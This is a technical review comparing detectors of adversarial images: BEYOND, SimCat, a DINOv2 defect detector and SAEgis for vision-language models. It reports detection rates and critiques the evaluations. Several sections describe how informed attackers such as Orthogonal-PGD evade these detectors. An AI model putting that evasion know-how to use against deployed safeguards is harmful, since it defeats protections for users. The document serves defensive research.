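(For step 5, the paper's pseudocode and detailed description both count the copies below the cutoff, which would flag the most consistent images. The rule given here follows the paper's overview, which flags images with low similarity.)

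Suppose an attack makes the classifier label an image of a cat "dog". The encoder's labelling network might still label 42 of the 50 copies "cat" and 8 "dog", so the label count is 8. For an ordinary cat image, the count might be 46. A threshold of 20 would separate the two images.

The encoder is SimSiam, which learns to give two views of the same image similar features without contrasting them with other images. BEYOND needs no attack samples, and He and colleagues set its thresholds using only benign images. It needs class labels to train the small network that labels the copies.

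Other encoders also work, with AUROCs for PGD on CIFAR-10 ranging from 89.3% with DeepCluster v2 to 98.3% with MoCo v3. He and colleagues attribute the weaker results to training that pulls images towards cluster centres instead of matching an image directly with its copies.

### The argument for why the copies should differ

Let x′ be an attacked image, W an alteration such as a crop, and v the shift that the attack causes in the encoder's features. The alteration also changes the attacker's pattern, so the copy Wx′ has a different shift, m. The encoder gives an untampered image and its copy nearly the same features, which leaves

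‖f(x′) − f(Wx′)‖ ≈ ‖v − m‖ ≥ ‖v‖ − ‖m‖

If the alteration weakens the attack, ‖m‖ is smaller than ‖v‖ and the attacked image must lie some distance from its copy. For example, if the attack causes a shift of 10 and the alteration cuts it to 4, the distance is at least 6. The attacked image then stands out if benign images and their copies are usually 1 apart.

The argument has a gap because He and colleagues assume only that ‖m‖ is smaller than ‖v‖. An alteration that cut the shift from 10 to 9.5 would meet that assumption but guarantee a distance of only 0.5, less than the benign distance in this example. They also assume that an attack on the classifier moves a separate encoder's features far. That may be true if the attacker ignores the encoder, but an attacker who knows about it can look for changes that don't move its features far.

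They did check which alterations weaken attacks. On 1,000 PGD images, they computed how often each alteration met a condition that limits the attack's effect on the altered copy's label. Rotation met it for 99.9% of the images, colour changes for 99.0%, cropping for 40.7% and mirroring for 25.9%. A detector using the three best alterations had an average AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 92.6% for one using the four worst.

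### Detection rates at two false-positive rates

The table gives the share of attacked images that BEYOND caught. In each cell, the first figure is for a false-positive rate of 5% and the second for 3%. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and the attacks targeted only the classifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% / 76.4% | 89.8% / 81.9% | 61.1% / 51.7% |
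| PGD | 82.8% / 69.5% | 85.9% / 76.0% | 89.8% / 82.2% |
| C&W | 91.5% / 85.3% | 92.0% / 84.3% | 76.7% / 68.5% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% / 88.3% | 90.9% / 83.9% | 84.3% / 72.1% |

These rates are much better than a distance score has achieved at this limit, and they vary less between attacks. But they fall quickly as the threshold gets stricter. On CIFAR-10, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 3% reduces PGD detection by 13 points and still leaves most of the false alarms. If one query in 1,000 were a PGD attack, about one flagged image in 61 would be an attack at the 5% rate, and one in 44 at the 3% rate.

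Detection is weakest for FGSM on ImageNet, perhaps because the labelling network is much less accurate there than the classifier. It labels 68.3% of benign ImageNet images correctly and the classifier 80.9%, so the two must disagree on at least 12.6% of them. A threshold that flags only 5% of benign images must therefore be loose enough to let many disagreements through, and some attacks will pass with them. On CIFAR-10, the two models' accuracies are within one percentage point of each other.

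The same weakness could cause false alarms on unfamiliar objects. Neither model has a correct label for an animal outside the known classes, and their predictions may well differ. A rare animal may still pass the similarity test as easily as a common one, because BEYOND doesn't measure distance to the training data. This is a conjecture, since the false-positive rates above come from benign images of the same datasets.

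BEYOND also needs a second network. Yun and colleagues calculate that it has 11.91 times as many parameters as the small classifier in one of their comparisons, and they object that it relies on a good self-supervised encoder for the type of image in question. However, a separate encoder makes it easier to replace the classifier. A detector that reads the classifier's internal features stops working properly after such a change, and *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem by adapting an existing detector to the new model. BEYOND's encoder can stay as it is, although the operator should reset the label threshold because the new classifier will agree with the encoder at a different rate.

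### BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier

He et al. also added BEYOND to four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Robust accuracy, measured under AutoAttack, counts both correct labels and the detector's rejections as successes. The last column is BEYOND's implied detection rate on attacks that fooled the classifier, calculated from the gain in robust accuracy.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy alone | With BEYOND | Harmful attacks caught |
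|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, larger | 62.2% | 81.3% | 51% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, smaller | 66.2% | 84.4% | 54% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 64.7% | 83.8% | 54% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 64.1% | 81.5% | 48% |

The gains are large, but BEYOND caught only about half of the harmful attacks, compared with 93% when AutoAttack targeted an ordinary classifier. To fool a robust classifier, an attack probably has to alter what the image seems to show, and that change may also fool the encoder and survive cropping or recolouring.

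Accuracy on benign images also appears to rise, from 92.23% to 92.83% for the smaller Rebuffi model, because the measure counts a benign image as a success if the classifier is wrong and the detector rejects it. If BEYOND flagged 5% of benign images, that 5% would consist of 2.8 points that the classifier got wrong and 2.2 points that it got right. Users would then get a correct label for about 90.0% of benign images, compared with 92.23% without the detector.

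### Attacks on both tests at once

An attacker who knows about BEYOND has to fool the classifier, make the copies' labels match the classifier's wrong answer, and keep the copies' representations close to the original's. He et al. argue that the last two goals conflict, because the image has to change a lot to alter the copies' labels but only slightly if the representations are to stay close. Both tests use the same encoder, so the gradients for the two goals often point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

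Their experiments support this up to a point. An attack on either test alone broke that test, and an attack on both was less effective. But when the perturbation limit went above 16/255, the attacker could meet both goals and BEYOND failed completely.

When the gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector cancel, an attack becomes harder to compute but not necessarily impossible. Orthogonal-PGD is designed for this situation. One version removes from each step toward one goal the part that would work against the other, and another version works on one goal at a time. The table shows the whole system's robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate, again counting rejections as correct.

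| System and version of the attack | Limit 0.01 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, orthogonal steps | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, one goal at a time | 79.6% | 8.0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, orthogonal steps | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, one goal at a time | 95.8% | 91.5% |

With an ordinary classifier, BEYOND performs well against changes of two or three brightness levels but poorly against changes of eight (8/255). The other detectors in the comparison did even worse at 8/255, with robust accuracies between 0% and 0.4%.

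The results for the adversarially trained classifier are hard to believe. An attacker who knows about BEYOND could submit the AutoAttack images from the earlier test, which brought all four systems down to 84.4% or lower. A well-designed informed attack should therefore be at least as effective, yet Orthogonal-PGD left the system at 91.5% or higher. Unless the two experiments used different classifiers or scoring rules, the informed attack was weaker than the uninformed one, and the true worst case is below 84.4% by an unknown amount. Tramèr's reduction is another reason for doubt, because 94.5% at 8/255 would imply that a classifier exists with roughly 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

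He and colleagues respond to the general worry about failed attacks by noting that their attack succeeds at large limits. This shows that the attack can work, but a better one might still do more damage at small limits. All of these figures come from BEYOND's own developers, and an attack by an outside group would be better evidence than more of their own tests.

### SimCat learns from a few attacks

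SimCat, the linear detector of Moayeri and Feizi, uses a much simpler algorithm. A fixed SimCLR encoder, trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 features φ(x). The detector flags the image if wᵀφ(x) + b is positive, where w is a list of 2,048 weights and b is a constant. Fitting w and b is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so there is a single best solution, which a computer finds quickly.

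Unlike SSD and BEYOND, SimCat needs attack samples, but not many. The table gives its accuracy at telling benign images from attacked ones. The ImageNet column covers eight types of attack at once.

| Attack samples per type | SVHN, PGD with L∞ limit 8/255 | SVHN, PGD with L2 limit 1.0 | ImageNet, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.5% | 71.9% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| 25 | 92.4% | 81.7% | 74.3% |
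| 50 | 94.2% | 85.7% | 76.5% |

Accuracy on SVHN from five pairs of benign and attacked images is over 85% in the paper's abstract but 82.5% in its results table, where it exceeds 85% only with ten pairs.

Moayeri and Feizi report accuracy, not separate false-positive and false-negative rates. Half the test images are benign and half are attacked, so the accuracy determines the sum of the two rates. At 82.5% accuracy, they add up to 35 points. The detector might flag 5% of benign images and miss 30% of attacks, or get 17.5% of each wrong. On ImageNet with 25 samples per attack, the sum is 51 points, which is far too high for a filter on mostly benign traffic.

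SimCat was tested on new attacks by training it on seven of the eight ImageNet attack types and testing it on the eighth. With 20 samples of each training type, accuracy averaged 71.1%. It was 80.1% on LPA, an attack that uses a model of human perception to limit how much it changes the image, and 79.4% on an attack that works through JPEG compression. On C&W, accuracy was 51.1%, about the same as guessing, and with only five samples per type it was 51.5%. C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so training on attacks that make larger changes may teach the detector little about it.

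SimCat is also easy to evade. An informed attacker altered the attacked ImageNet images a second time, by an L2 distance of up to 2.0. That is about a sixth of the distance that changing every pixel value by 8/255 would produce. Detection fell to 39.25%. (The caption describes this figure as the share that evaded the detector, but the text treats a higher value as better, so it is presumably the share still caught.)

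Moayeri and Feizi then hardened the detector over 20 rounds. In each round, they attacked the current detector, added the resulting images to the training data, refitted the detector, and moved the old weights part of the way towards the new ones. Detection under the same attack rose to 71.7%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 73.6%. The procedure takes about 15 minutes because only the linear part changes. The test used the same type of attack as the training, so the result is only weak evidence of how the hardened detector would perform against a stronger attack.

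### Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features

A distance score remains vulnerable to attack even with a newer, larger encoder. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) attacks a detector that finds defects in photographs of manufactured parts. The detector uses DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder from Meta that many current vision systems build on.

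The detector can work with just one to eight photographs of flawless parts. DINOv2 divides each photograph into about a thousand small patches and computes features for each patch, which the detector stores. For a new photograph, the detector finds the cosine distance from each patch to the most similar stored patch. The image's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, so a scratch on one corner of a part can raise the score.

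The choice of nearest patch can jump from one stored patch to another after a tiny change, which gives an attacker unreliable gradients. Khan and Krawczyk solved this by training a small network to predict the distance and running PGD through that network. The attack raises the scores of flawless parts and lowers those of defective ones. Their defence has two parts:

- PatchShift scores eight versions of the image, all but one of them shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score at each position. A shift breaks the match between the attacker's pattern and the encoder's grid of patches.
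- FeaturePurifier is a small network that learns to turn the features of noisy or attacked photographs back into those of the originals.

The table gives the AUROC with four stored photographs and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The "informed attack" computes gradients through both parts of the defence and averages them over random shifts.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Informed attack, with defence |
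|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

Without the defence, the attack usually makes defective parts score as more normal than flawless ones. The defence restores some of the separation, but not enough for a strict threshold. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 67.1% would mean catching about 15% of defects at a false-positive rate of 5%. On VisA, the informed attack did slightly less damage than the uninformed one, so it can't be the strongest attack.

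Larger versions of DINOv2 did worse with the same defence. On MVTec-AD, the AUROC under attack was 76.2% with the smallest encoder and below 70% with both larger ones. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper networks amplify small changes to the image.

The detector needs no attack samples, and the defence makes its own from the four stored photographs, using the distance-predicting network. Khan and Krawczyk trained that network on 50 other flawless photographs, so the defence indirectly depends on those photographs too. Like the hardened detectors in the previous section, the defended detector would make a poor attack filter, because FeaturePurifier is designed to remove the traces of tampering.

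### Sparse autoencoders on vision-language models

Another recent detector protects vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) calls it SAEgis. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and learns by reconstructing the original activations. Here the list has 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. Training used 500,000 samples and needed no attacks. The next steps do:

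1. Run 800 benign and 100 attacked images through the model. Give each feature a score for each image that combines how strongly and how widely it is active.
2. Subtract each feature's average score on benign images from its average on attacked ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest difference.
3. For a new image, count how many of the 256 are active, averaged over the parts of the image.
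4. Flag the image if this count exceeds the 98th percentile for 100 other benign images, which aims at a false-positive rate of 2%.

The best version averages the counts from three layers of the model. Ten attacked images were enough for fairly good results, but the method did not work without any. The reconstruction error, which would have provided a label-free anomaly score, was almost the same for benign and attacked images. This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that identifying which features matter for detection requires examples.

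The paper reports precision and recall on 100 benign and 100 attacked images, so we can calculate the false-positive rate. For example, if the detector catches 92 attacks with a precision of 69.1%, it flagged 92/0.691 = 133 images, of which 41 were benign, so the false-positive rate is 41%. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate, then the detection rate, for the three-layer version. NIPS17 and LLaVA are collections of everyday images, and the column headings name three attacks made for vision-language models.

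| Features and threshold from | Tested on | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset | Same dataset | 0–2% / 92–100% | 1–5% / 91–100% | 1–5% / 92–100% |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 1% / 93% | 1% / 90% | 1% / 92% |
| LLaVA | Medical | 13% / 97% | 3% / 91% | 2% / 93% |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 3% / 100% | 19% / 100% | 22% / 100% |
| Medical | LLaVA | 2% / 100% | 10% / 99% | 16% / 99% |

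On familiar data, the false-positive rate averages about 2%, which is the target. On new datasets it averages about 8% and reaches 22%. The single-layer version reached 41% in the example above. The threshold often fails to keep the rate at or below the target on new datasets, although the paper says it does. A simpler detector based on average activations did even worse, and flagged every benign LLaVA image after calibration on medical images.

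By contrast, when the 256 features came from SSA-CWA and the test used one of the other attacks, the false-positive rate stayed between 0% and 2%, because the benign images were familiar. A late layer alone caught only 28% to 58% of the new attacks, while the first vision layer caught 83% to 98% and the three layers together caught 90% to 99%. The two newer attacks closely resemble each other, so these results cover little more than one new kind of attack. None of the three attacks is designed to keep the feature count low.

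### Which results can be compared

The table compares these detectors with the distance scores and the verifier from earlier sections. In the last column, "classifier" means the attacker targeted only a model, and "full" means the attack also targeted the detector. A dash means the source doesn't give the figure with the result.

| Method and data | Signal | FPR | TPR | Attack | Limit | Attacker's knowledge |
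|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD filter in *Morphence-2.0*, CIFAR-10 | Distance to training data | 8% | 44% | PGD | 0.3 | Classifier |
| Mahalanobis (Lorenz and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | Distance in the classifier's features | 5% | 52% | PGD | 8/255 | Classifier |
| BEYOND, CIFAR-10 | Agreement with altered copies | 5% | 82.8% | PGD | 8/255 | Classifier |
| BEYOND, CIFAR-10 | Agreement with altered copies | 5% | 8.0% (robust accuracy) | Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | Full |
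| Verifier, CIFAR-10 | Second network's view of the label | 5% | 38.8% | PGD | 8/255 | Full |
| SimCat, SVHN, five pairs | Linear rule on SimCLR features | — | — (accuracy 82.5%) | PGD | 8/255 | Classifier |
| SimCat, ImageNet, hardened | Linear rule on SimCLR features | — | 71.7% | PGD | L2 2.0, added to an earlier attack | Full |
| DINOv2 with defence, MVTec-AD | Distance to nearest stored patch | — | — (AUROC 67.1%) | PGD | 8/255 | Full |
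| SAEgis, new datasets | Count of attack-related features | 1–22% | 90–100% | Three attacks on vision-language models | — | Classifier |

The fairest comparison is between the Mahalanobis detector and BEYOND when the PGD attacker knows only the classifier. The dataset, limit and false-positive rate are the same. The classifiers and PGD settings may differ, but those differences probably can't explain a gap of 31 points.

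The comparison between BEYOND and the verifier is looser when the attacker has full knowledge. BEYOND's 8.0% includes any attacks that failed to fool the classifier, while the verifier's 38.8% covers only successful attacks, so the real gap may be wider. But Orthogonal-PGD may be a stronger attack than the one the verifier faced, and the verifier, unlike BEYOND, was trained on attacks.

The SSD filter's row can't be ranked against the others because its limit was probably almost ten times as large and its false-positive rate was higher. The SimCat, DINOv2 and SAEgis rows differ from the rest in data, measures or, for DINOv2, the task.
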